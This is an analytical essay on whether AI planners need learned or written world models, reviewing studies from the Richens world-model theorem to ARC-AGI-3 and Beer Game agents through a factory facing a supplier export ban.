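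Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can be optimal for immediate results without having learned any transition probabilities. It needs a world model for long-horizon goals, such as deciding when the factory should start qualification.

Many real agents would fail the regret condition on at least some goals, so the researchers trained agents on random experience in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the transition probabilities recovered from the agents' choices were still accurate on average. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts for agents that satisfy the condition.

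Because the theorem assumes fixed probabilities, it leaves the question of policy shocks almost entirely open. A ban could be treated as a rare event within fixed dynamics, but the theorem doesn't require the agent to know about it. A ban that changes the dynamics falls outside the theorem. An agent that satisfied the condition before the ban contains an accurate model of deliveries as they were then, but the proof doesn't guarantee how quickly it would learn the new dynamics. Richens and colleagues distinguish new goals in a familiar environment, which their theorem covers, from new environments, for which an earlier theorem requires knowledge of causes. Their theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which is false for a firm that can go bankrupt.

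*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two other restrictions by covering agents that see only part of the state and agents that choose at random, though in the random case δ must be below one half. It also requires competence only on a smaller set of goals. It still assumes that the dynamics don't change over time.

Neither paper shows that present language models satisfy the condition. The experiment used small agents trained for the purpose, and the theorem applies only to agents already shown to be competent at long-horizon goals. A language-model planner that often fails at those goals could have learned very little about the dynamics. The theorem also doesn't favour relying on the language model to learn them. Richens and colleagues take it as a reason to build explicit world models, because an agent that must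 learn the dynamics anyway may as well learn them directly.

### Language models as next-state predictors

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether language models can learn dynamics. In five text environments, they gave models a record of earlier actions and results plus a new action, and asked them to predict the environment's next response and whether the task had succeeded. They also trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on records of GPT-4o acting in four of the environments, including its failures. For the fifth, StableToolBench, they used an existing public dataset.

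| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventure games) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

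The percentages count only predictions that match the real response exactly, so they understate accuracy where the same state can be described in several ways. Even so, training on actions and results matters more than general ability. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way beat every much larger model that had only instructions or a few examples. Adding more examples to the prompt didn't close the gap, because accuracy levelled off after 10 to 20.

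The two near-perfect scores come from environments where the simulator also supplied its full starting configuration, which can include things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. TextWorld doesn't provide this. For a purchasing planner, the equivalent would be access to the supplier's order book.

The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Accuracy in the three simpler environments levelled off at around 20,000 recorded episodes, but in StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000 samples. The factory's 520 or so orders over ten years would be far too few to train a model this way.

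Accurate single steps don't guarantee an accurate rollout, so Li and colleagues had agents complete whole tasks inside the trained model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment. For the Qwen model, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where the model had to generate the search results itself. With GPT-4o as the agent, the WebShop ratio was 0.56, and it rose to nearly 1 when the rollout began from real search results. A factory could similarly start each rollout from the actual ledger and a real quotation instead of having the model generate them.

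#### Behaviour under distribution shift

The researchers tested ALFWorld with rearranged rooms and with types of room absent from training. Success on replayed actions stayed close to success in the real environment, so the models hadn't simply memorised particular layouts. But these tests changed the states the models encountered without changing the dynamics. Actions had the same effects as before, so opening a drawer still revealed its contents.

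Another shift came from changing the agent. In SciWorld, a world model trained only on GPT-4o's behaviour was much less reliable for the weaker GPT-4o mini, whose mistakes led to situations that GPT-4o rarely encountered. The consistency ratio for GPT-4o mini was 0.49. It rose to 0.81 when the training data was replaced with the same number of episodes from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o mini. Similarly, a model trained on a buyer's records has little basis for predicting the outcome of a large order with a second supplier if the buyer never placed one.

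#### Gains to agents

In WebShop, checking out ends the task and cannot be undone. Li and colleagues had agents use the trained model to predict whether a purchase would succeed before committing to it. If the model predicted failure, the agent kept shopping.

Every agent improved with these checks at every setting. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9% with up to ten checks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 61% to 65% with four. More checking didn't always help, possibly because each check is another opportunity for a mistake. GPT-4 Turbo improved from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but reached only 29.4% with up to ten.

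This is useful evidence for checking irreversible orders, but it doesn't show that a planner can do without a second model, because the agent and the predictor were different language models. The trained predictor was in effect a separate world model that worked in text.

Another experiment comes closer to having one model do both jobs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict next states, then to imitate successful behaviour, and finally to improve through reinforcement learning. It succeeded more often in ALFWorld and SciWorld than the same model trained without the first stage, and the paper reports a 15% gain in SciWorld. Learning the dynamics first made the model a better planner, at least while the dynamics stayed the same.

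### Exploring before the task

A planner can also learn about an environment after training, without changing its weights. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called dynamics grounding. In its example, an agent on a travel website expects the "Go" button to show flights, but the button opens a calendar. The agent has to learn this before it can make a plan that works.

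The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads a general description of the website and invents exploratory goals. One might be to find out what happens if a new user searches without choosing a date.
2. An agent pursues each goal and tries actions it hasn't taken before.
3. After every action, a language model compares the page before and after and writes down what the action did, for example that clicking "Go" opens a calendar.
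4. A reasoning model removes trivial and repeated rules. The remaining rules go into the planner's prompt for all later tasks.

The resulting world model is a list of sentences. The planner reads them before it acts but never trains on them.

The main test was WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of several kinds of website. On the tasks that require more than one site, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 2% without exploration to 23% with it. There are only 48 such tasks, so the rise is from 1 success to about 11. The 2% is also oddly low, since the weaker GPT-4o mini scored 12% both with and without exploration.

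On individual sites, GPT-4.1 improved from 29% to 42% on a Reddit-style forum and slightly on maps, but got worse by 3 or 4 points each on GitLab and both shopping sites. Chen and colleagues suggest that where a website works as common sense would predict, the rules add little and the longer prompt hurts performance.

GPT-4.1 reportedly improved from 30% to 35% overall. But weighting each site's result by its number of tasks gives about 34% before and 35% after, so the true gain may be closer to one point than five. GPT-4o mini's reported improvement, from 12% to 18%, does match its results for each site.

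Results with GPT-4o mini also allow a direct comparison with a separately trained world model. An earlier system used an eight-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next page, which raised GPT-4o mini's success rate only to 13.5%. That system needed training data from 870 invented tasks and took about 140 seconds to simulate actions at each step. Dynamics grounding needed no training and 50 exploratory runs in total, and it used roughly 7 million tokens per site. GPT-4o mini did just as well when it explored for itself as when GPT-4.1 explored for it, so the gain didn't depend on help from a stronger model.

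A factory could use some of this. An agent could ask several suppliers for quotations, look up delivery times and learn how the ordering system behaves. But it couldn't use repeated trials to find out how long qualification takes.

In WebArena, the websites worked the same way during exploration and during the tasks. If the agent had instead explored before a ban, its rules about the old supplier would be out of date. However, somebody can correct a written rule in a few seconds, without the new data that a trained network needs.

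### Learning unfamiliar rules

Language models are already familiar with websites, so an environment whose rules a model can't have read about is a stricter test of whether it can learn dynamics. Two benchmarks use such environments, with very different results.

#### AutumnBench

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble arcade games and others simulate things like plant growth. The agent first explores a world for as long as it likes, without a goal or reward, and may reset it at any time. It then faces one of three tasks, for a total of 129 across the benchmark:

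- In masked-frame prediction, it sees a partly hidden sequence of events and chooses from six options what the hidden part of the last frame contains.
- In planning, it must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without resetting.
- In change detection, one of the rules changes while the agent is interacting with the world, and it must identify the earliest step at which the change shows. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.

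Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better than all five models in every environment and on every type of task. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the human score on each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had a single attempt. The researchers chose that percentile because they thought many low scores reflected a lack of effort.

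People and models also explored differently. Resetting the world and waiting to see what would happen each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7% of every model's. Claude never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a sensible way to test whether one change makes a difference. The researchers think this explains part of the gap, though they didn't test whether more resets would have improved the models' scores.

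The models' other weakness is more relevant to policy shocks. They often detected that new observations contradicted a learned rule but kept using that rule to make predictions. A purchasing planner with this weakness could receive notice that a supplier is banned and still include its deliveries in the plan.

#### ARC-AGI-3

All five models in that comparison date from 2025, and a newer benchmark shows how quickly such results can become obsolete. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of original turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The games contain no words or numbers, and the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal by acting.

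The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, and thinking between actions doesn't count. This is a reasonable measure for a planner that must limit its real actions, since it penalises an agent that learns the rules by trying everything. People could solve all the games, but frontier AI systems scored below 1% when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026.

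OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This result used the standard harness, the software that passes each game frame to the model and returns its moves. The model decides which notes to carry forward from turn to turn. With a different harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. With that harness and its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

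The 62.7% figure is fairer to compare with other companies' models because it comes from the standard harness, which is the same for all of them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used a different harness for each model. The harness has a large effect. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's preferred arrangement even with its reasoning effort set to "none". *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's earlier finding, in July, that its scores tripled with one setting to retain reasoning and another to compress the conversation. This fits the idea in *Belief-State Engine* that some planning failures come from a poor summary of what has happened so far. A model may have worked out the dynamics and then lost them between turns.

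ARC Prize found that Astra's notes described each game as a compact set of rules, objects and planned moves, written in a shorthand the model had invented. Neither harness supplied a trained world model.

In March there was good evidence that language models could not learn unfamiliar dynamics by acting, but by September that claim was wrong for games of this kind. The result also counts against LeCun's view that developers must train a language model for every situation it may encounter, though he might reply that Astra is no longer a pure language model.

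The rise may mean less than it appears to. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, argues that simple strategies such as repeating one action are enough for all 25 public games, so those games can't be used to test whether an agent explores intelligently. This criticism doesn't directly address Astra's scores, which come from a separate semi-private set. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on huge numbers of tasks resembling its two earlier benchmarks. The same may have happened with the third, so some of the improvement could reflect practice with similar games.

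#### What the two benchmarks leave out

AutumnBench tests a change in the rules, but the agent only has to report when the change happened, not fix a plan that is already under way. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to carry out a whole plan, but the rules are deterministic, and the environment doesn't change until the agent makes its next move. Some games even let it undo its last action. A factory keeps using parts while its planner thinks, and it can't recover a wasted week. Neither benchmark includes an announcement in prose, a six-week delay before an action has any effect, or a penalty beyond a lower score.

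ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. It wrote another to check its predictions against what had happened. A planner would need this kind of check to notice an unannounced change. The model had learned the dynamics itself, but it had put them into a simulator that people could read and edit.

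## The case for written simulators, solvers and rule checks

In the maze game, Astra had to infer the rules before it could write programs that predicted the guards' movements. A purchasing planner often starts with many of the rules and flows, because people already know them. On the third view, the language model should only translate the situation into a model that people can inspect, and a solver or simulator should then compute the consequences.

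Among written models, a rule check reports whether a plan breaks a constraint, a simulator calculates what the plan would yield, and a solver searches for the best plan within the constraints. Suppose the factory plans to start qualification in week 4. A rule check would pass this plan, a simulator would report 360 parts, and a solver would return a different plan that yields 540. Written models can also be combined with learned ones. ReflectiChain relies on a learned world model but includes a hand-written feasibility check.

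### Proposing plans and checking them

The best-known proposal of this kind is LLM-Modulo, by Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that language models retrieve approximate plans instead of working them out. One of their reasons was that a model takes the same time to produce each token (a word or part of a word) however hard the question is, which they thought ruled out principled reasoning.

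The other reason was that language models did poorly in experiments, both at planning and at checking answers. In Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 problems from instructions alone. It solved none when the actions and objects had misleading names, although renaming them makes no difference to a conventional planner. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to graph-colouring problems, the results got worse because it rejected correct solutions it had already found.

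Kambhampati and colleagues also explain why the grounding gap is easy to miss. People often ask for plans they don't intend to carry out exactly, such as a general plan for a wedding. In such a plan, nobody notices when two steps need the same resource at the same time.

LLM-Modulo puts the language model in a loop with external critics:

1. The language model proposes a plan and converts it into the format that each critic needs.
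2. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for example in its timing and use of resources. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge matters such as style.
3. A controller combines the criticisms and returns them to the language model, which tries again.
4. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan.

People help write the critics' model once per domain and help complete the specification once per problem, but they don't take part in every round. A plan that passes is correct according to the critics' model. The loop may never produce such a plan, because the critics can only test what the language model proposes.

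VAL is a program that checks plans against a formal description of the available actions. With its feedback, the models' performance in Blocks World rose to 82% within 15 rounds. Performance reached 70% in a logistics domain, but only about 10% in the version of Blocks World with misleading names, where the models seldom proposed anything plausible.

These models are long out of date, but *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still described the planning ability of language models as contested and cited their failures as a reason for external checks. *SokoBench* (2026) tested a setup in which people write the rules of a box-pushing puzzle, the language model describes the particular puzzle, and a conventional planner solves it. This was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone, but the delay would matter little to a factory with several days to decide.

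External checks are useful even if language models can plan, because a very capable planner can still misread a stock figure, and its prose gives the reader no easy way to find the mistake. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that someone has to write the simulator, and that a conventional solver may be orders of magnitude more efficient than their loop on problems it can handle by itself. The factory's problem is small enough for a conventional solver to handle alone.

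### The factory as an optimisation problem

For each week t from 1 to 10, let uₜ be the parts used, sₜ the stock at the end of the week, aₜ the deliveries from the old supplier and bₜ those from the substitute. Let q_w be 1 if qualification starts in week w and 0 otherwise. The solver chooses these values to maximise

u₁ + … + u₁₀ − c × (q₁ + … + q₁₀)

where c is the cost of the engineers' time, expressed in parts. The constraints are as follows.

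| Constraint | Source of the figures | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Stock balance: sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + aₜ + bₜ − uₜ, with s₀ = 300 and sₜ ≥ 0 | Ledger | Unchanged |
| Line capacity: 0 ≤ uₜ ≤ 100 | Factory | Unchanged |
| Old supplier: 0 ≤ aₜ ≤ 100 | Past supply | aₜ = 0 |
| Substitute: 0 ≤ bₜ ≤ 60 × (q₁ + … + qₜ₋₆), so bₜ = 0 before week 7 | Quotation and engineers' estimate | Unchanged |
| At most one start: q₁ + … + q₁₀ ≤ 1 | Factory | Unchanged |

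Before the ban, the best plan uses 1,000 parts and never starts qualification, because the line already runs at full capacity. After the ban, the best plan starts qualification in week 1 and uses 540 parts, if c is below the 240 parts the substitute will supply. No plan can do better, because adding up the ten stock balances shows that total use can't exceed the initial 300 parts plus four weeks of deliveries at 60 a week.

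Changing one line changes the solver's answer from "never" to "now". Other versions of the ban need equally small edits. If it took effect after two weeks, aₜ would be 0 only from week 3, and the total would be 740. If a licence allowed 30 parts a week, the line would become aₜ ≤ 30 and the total would be 840. The model also shows which estimates matter most. Each extra week of qualification lowers the total by 60 parts, while each extra part in the substitute's weekly capacity raises it by only 4.

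None of these edits needs new data. The stock balance holds under any export law, and the ban doesn't directly affect the speed of the production line or the time that tests take. The ban makes one line of the simulator wrong, and the notice supplies the replacement. A trained network has no single line to edit, so correcting it would normally take examples of orders that were never delivered.

*World Editing* (2026) treats altering part of an executable world while preserving the rest as a separate skill. It ranks edits by depth, from a change in one property to changes that affect several connected systems. The ban's direct effect is a shallow edit, but its indirect effects may be deeper. If the old supplier's other customers also turn to the substitute, the factory might get only 30 parts a week from it, which would reduce the total to 420. The notice doesn't contain that figure, so the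 factory would need new information in that case.

### Programs as world models

A language model can also write the simulator, as *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes. The language model writes the code once and the code computes every transition, so people can inspect and rerun the simulator.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, describes such a system. The system first plays a few games, making random moves, and records them. A language model then uses the records and the written rules to write Python functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, the rewards and the end of the game. Every recorded transition becomes a test. When the program fails a test, the language model receives the error message and tries to fix the code, until the program passes every test or the budget runs out. A search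 algorithm then uses the program to look ahead and choose moves.

This system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games when Gemini chose its moves directly. Four of the games were new, so the language model couldn't have been trained on them. Some games had hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. For these, the language model wrote another function to infer the possible hidden states.

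The method also works without written rules, by learning from experience. *PatchWorld* (2026) describes a system that induces a program from recorded text interactions and repairs it locally when a replay reveals a counterexample. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, added a check during play. The agent's program predicts the next frame of the game, the agent makes one move, and a plan executor cancels the remaining moves if the real frame differs. A factory could do the same with deliveries, stopping to revise its plan if the model predicted 60 parts and only 40 arrived.

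That agent solved 15 of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with GPT-5.5, but its design combined several features. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (Rodionov, 2026) later separated these features in an ablation that compared four agents. The first had to keep a text description of the game. The second also had to maintain an executable model. The third received repeated prompts to simplify that model, and the fourth also had to reproduce every recorded frame exactly, with templates and checking programs to help. The table gives each agent's ARC-AGI-3 score.

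| Language model and reasoning effort | Text | Executable model | With simplification | With simplification and replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

In three of the four settings, the agent with an executable model but without replay checks did worse than the agent with text. The agent with replay checks always came first, but its lead over the text agent was between 2 and 13 points, and it used substantially more resources. Changing the language model often made a larger difference. Each combination played each game only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

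With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the text agent completed every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan. However, all four agents could write and run temporary Python code, so it isn't a clean test of planning in prose. The games were also public before the model's release, so the model may have seen them in training.

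The results suggest that a strong model may not need to maintain a simulator to find a good plan for the factory. They are weaker evidence about whether a manager could check the plan, since the score counts only levels and actions.

### Choosing among simulators

A planner may have several simulators whose assumptions differ. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) presents MechSim, which helps a language model choose among them and use their results. MechSim represents each simulator as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows are mechanisms, with a list of assumptions attached. Language-model agents run the simulators with different parameters and assumptions to find out which of these drive the results. Explanations must follow paths in the graph, and another agent checks them against the simulator's behaviour and the scientific literature.

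In an example about school closures during an epidemic, two of three simulators had no variable for hospital patients. The third predicted a peak of 12,400 patients for 3,000 beds. A planner with only the first two would have seen no sign of the shortage and could have judged the policy a success. A stock model with no qualification period would likewise not show the harm from waiting.

Yang and colleagues also tested MechSim on supply chains, with four candidate simulators:

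- a single stage that orders up to a fixed stock level every period;
- an inventory that reorders only when stock falls below a threshold;
- a three-level chain in which each level follows its own reorder rule;
- the Beer Game, a four-level chain with delays, in which small changes in demand cause increasingly large swings in orders further up.

A more detailed simulator served as the ground truth. It modelled one plant, one warehouse, two distribution centres and four distributors, with random daily demand and delivery times. The six candidate policies were to do nothing, raise reorder points by 50%, cut processing times by 30%, share demand information, increase order sizes by 30%, or use emergency replenishment. The detailed simulator scored each policy by its inventory costs, unmet demand and implementation cost. For each method, the table gives the average share of its top three policies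 that were also among the detailed simulator's best-scoring policies.

| Language model | Best of three other reasoning methods | MechSim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3-235B | 0.87 | 0.91 |

These scores are less impressive than they look. With Claude, MechSim's top three contained 2.7 preferred policies on average, which the paper reports as 54% of all the preferred policies. That implies that about five of the six candidates were preferred, so choosing three at random would give a precision of about 0.83. The top-five results are also inconsistent with each other. With only six candidates, a precision of 0.84 implies that MechSim found at least 70% of the preferred policies, but the reported figure is 57%.

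The forecasting test is more informative. The methods had to choose which simulator would best predict 28 days of demand in Walmart sales data. Regret measured how much larger the chosen simulator's error was than the best simulator's. With Claude, MechSim's first choice had 22% lower regret than the best alternative's. The reduction was 13% with DeepSeek and 59% with Qwen.

Neither test included a policy shock. The plant in the detailed simulator has unlimited stock, so supply can't stop at the source. Simulating an export ban would first require changing that assumption. MechSim's graphs should make such assumptions visible.

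### Objections and replies

One objection is that people can write equations only for mechanisms they understand. The stock balance is easy, but nobody has an exact equation for how customers react to late deliveries. A partial reply is to write down what is known and learn the rest. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated businesses. A language model writes code for fixed effects, such as paying for a new oven. It also proposes a causal graph of which uncertain variables influence which others. The system then refines the graph and fits its probabilities to recorded data.

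In a coffee-shop simulator, a planner using CASSANDRA managed inventory and prices for 50 days and finished with an average budget of 9,951. It finished with 4,853 when the model treated the uncertain variables as independent, and with 1,670 when the search for a causal graph started at random, without the language model's suggestions. CASSANDRA also found that satisfied customers increased the number of customers on the same day, which the written description hadn't stated. But it wrongly linked the stocks of coffee and milk, and its budgets were compared only with those of weakened versions of itself. The rules of the business also didn't change during the test, so the learned part of the model could still go wrong after a ban.

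A written model can also have the wrong structure and pass its tests. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small board game with a tiebreak rule that decides 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program without the rule matched every transition in its test sample and was right about at least 98% of the states that its planner visited. It still won only 40.4% of games, compared with 49.5% for a planner with the correct rules. The expected harm is

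danger = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)ᴺ

where r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and N is the number of games in the test. The cost here is 0.091, the difference between the two win rates. A test of 20 random games would miss the rule 60% of the time, and one of 100 games 8% of the time. By the same formula, ten years of weekly orders would have a 61% chance of containing no example of a rule that matters in one week every twenty years, if the weeks are independent.

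The language models encoded the rules they were given but never inferred the missing one, even with more examples and with examples chosen to reveal it. The study is a single-author preprint that tested versions of GPT-5.4. If the finding holds more widely, it supports using written models for announced bans, where the new rule is available as text, but counts against using them when a supplier stops delivering without notice.

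It also suggests testing programs with competent play as well as random play. In another game, designed so that random testing would miss the program's fault, replacing one of 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner was enough to expose it. The factory should likewise check the predictions its chosen plan depends on, starting with the 60 parts a week expected from the substitute.

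Legal texts are riskier to translate than game rules because they are often ambiguous. Suppose the ban covers indirect sales, but the language model sets only direct deliveries to zero and leaves purchases through a dealer abroad as an option. A solver maximising output would then build its plan around those purchases, which is model exploitation in a written model. SokoBench's parser, which checks that a problem is well formed, wouldn't catch this error, and LLM-Modulo would guarantee only that the plan satisfies the mistranslated rule.

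A written model has the advantage that a lawyer can read the faulty line. The lawyer can also supply test cases, such as a direct order, an order through a dealer and an order placed before the ban, each with the correct legal answer. These would serve the same purpose as the recorded transitions in Lehrach and colleagues' system. Where the law is ambiguous, they would force someone to decide how to interpret it, though the law itself would stay ambiguous.

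The hardest objection to answer is that people respond to rules. Other buyers may compete for the substitute's parts, or the government may extend the ban to the substitute's country. Yang and colleagues mention behavioural responses and compliance among the assumptions that determine whether a simulator's conclusions are valid. A written model can include behaviour. The Beer Game, for example, has a rule for how people place orders. But that rule is also subject to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that behaviour observed under one policy may change under another.

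The factory can at least simulate several cases. If the substitute can supply 60, 30 or 0 parts a week, starting immediately yields 540, 420 or 300 parts. Starting later never yields more, so starting now is sound unless the engineers' time costs more than the expected extra parts are worth. However, the output the factory can safely promise its own customers depends on which supply figure turns out to be right.

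## Do planners fail for want of dynamics, or because they miss the change?

Suppose the planner receives the notice of the ban today, but the factory doesn't start qualification until week 4. The planner may have accounted for the end of deliveries but failed to predict how a six-week delay would affect output. Or it may have kept including 100 parts a week from the old supplier in its plan until the shelf was empty. The factory ends up 180 parts short either way, but the remedies differ. A simulator or world model would help predict the effect of the delay, but if it still included the old deliveries, it would make the second mistake worse.

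A real ban involves both delay and change, so the two explanations are hard to distinguish using records of past bans. An experimenter can separate delay from change by keeping the environment fixed and studying delay alone, or by keeping the task fixed and changing one condition.

### Delay without a shock

The Beer Game, one of the simulators that Yang and colleagues gave to MechSim, began in the 1960s as a management exercise. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, each player decides only how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Holding stock costs money, and so do unfilled orders, which the player must ship later. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players can't communicate, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive.

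The delay makes the game hard. Suppose a wholesaler is 10 units short and orders 10 extra. Nothing has arrived a week later, so it orders another 10 extra, ignoring its pipeline inventory (the goods already on order). When both shipments arrive, the shortage becomes a surplus. The distributor, in turn, sees a jump in orders that doesn't reflect customer demand, and may overreact too. This growth in order swings up the supply chain is called the bullwhip effect.

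In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language-model agents. Customers bought 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. Each game lasted 25 weeks, and they ran each set-up 30 times. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions.

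The best configuration used Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, with improved instructions, shared data and a spending limit, and its agents' total costs were up to 80% lower than the students'. Most of the gain came from the choice of model, since agents using Qwen-3 4B without these aids already had costs 77% lower than the students', compared with 33% lower for GPT-5 mini. These percentages are approximate, because combining them with the two models' average costs gives different averages for the students, about 6,900 and 5,900. Long and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experienced managers played about as well as students, so students may be a harder benchmark than they seem.

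| Agents | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

#### Agent bullwhip

The worst runs cost about twice the average, although the customers, the instructions and the starting position were the same every time. Long and colleagues trace this to what they call agent bullwhip. Let qₖ,ₜ be the order that firm k places in week t, and let σ²ₖ,ₜ be the variance of that order across repeated runs with the same customer demand. Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance grows up the chain or over time:

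σ²ₖ,ₜ > σ²ₖ₋₁,ₜ  or  σ²ₖ,ₜ₊₁ > σ²ₖ,ₜ

Agent bullwhip concerns how much the same week's order varies from one game to another, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders vary from week to week within one game. In the Qwen games, the retailer's orders differed only slightly between games, but the distributor's and the factory's differed a great deal. These differences grew as the game went on, because an early difference in one order changes the stock and backlog on which later orders depend.

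The total variance of an order has two parts:

Var(q) = Var_D( E[q | D] ) + E_D( Var[q | D] )

Here D is customer demand over the whole game. The first part comes from differences in demand, and the second is the variation that remains when demand is the same. To isolate the second part, the researchers held demand at 4 units a week. Orders still varied between runs, and the variation increased up the chain and over time. Nothing in the environment had changed, so the planners can't have failed by missing a change.

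For the factory under an export ban, an unstable planner might start qualification immediately in nine runs out of ten and wait until week 4 in the other. It would average 522 parts, close to the best possible 540. But the factory faces the ban only once, with a one in ten chance of losing 180 parts.

#### Why voting doesn't help

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a common way to get more consistent answers is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, first with 10 answers and then with 100. Orders still varied widely between runs, and some were still extreme. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

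The researchers conclude that the models lack a stable rule for ordering. They make systematic errors, such as overreacting to a backlog or neglecting pipeline inventory, and a vote among a hundred answers with the same error still produces a bad order. Systematic error can't be the whole explanation, because it would make every run bad in the same way. Some votes must have been close enough to go either way, and the delays then enlarged the differences between runs. This is consistent with Long and colleagues' mathematical account, in which variation still passes up the supply chain unless voting reduces it almost to zero in each decision.

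#### Limits and further training

A guardrail is a fixed limit on what an agent may do. Here, it capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. This reduced Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. In an earlier test, a budget limit reduced the same model's average cost by only 3%, but it reduced GPT-5 mini's by 25% and Llama 4 Maverick's by 41%.

A limit stops panic buying without making the agent any better at planning. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a tight limit can also prevent a sensible response to a real shock. If an export ban were to take effect in two weeks, the factory might want to buy heavily before then, and a limit based on ordinary consumption would block that.

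The other remedy was reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The researchers simulated a group of games and calculated each agent's costs from every week to the end of the game. They then compared each result with the results for the same agent and week in the other games:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The reward is the negative of the cost, so an order has a positive advantage when the costs that follow it are lower than usual. Training makes such orders more likely. One model learned from all four positions in the chain, but during play each agent still saw only its own position. Training reduced the average cost from 1,585 to 952 and made extreme orders much rarer. Adding the spending limit brought little further improvement.

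In the training games, demand was random but its average stayed the same throughout each game. In the test game, demand doubled to 8 a week in week 5. The trained agents therefore coped with an unannounced change they hadn't practised. The change was modest, though, because 8 a week was within the range of demand they had trained on.

Training a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's costs, gave worse results than no training. Long and colleagues blame the lack of system-wide cost information. But their successful version also scored each agent on its own costs, so training one model on all four positions may have mattered more. A real factory would struggle to do this because its suppliers keep their own records.

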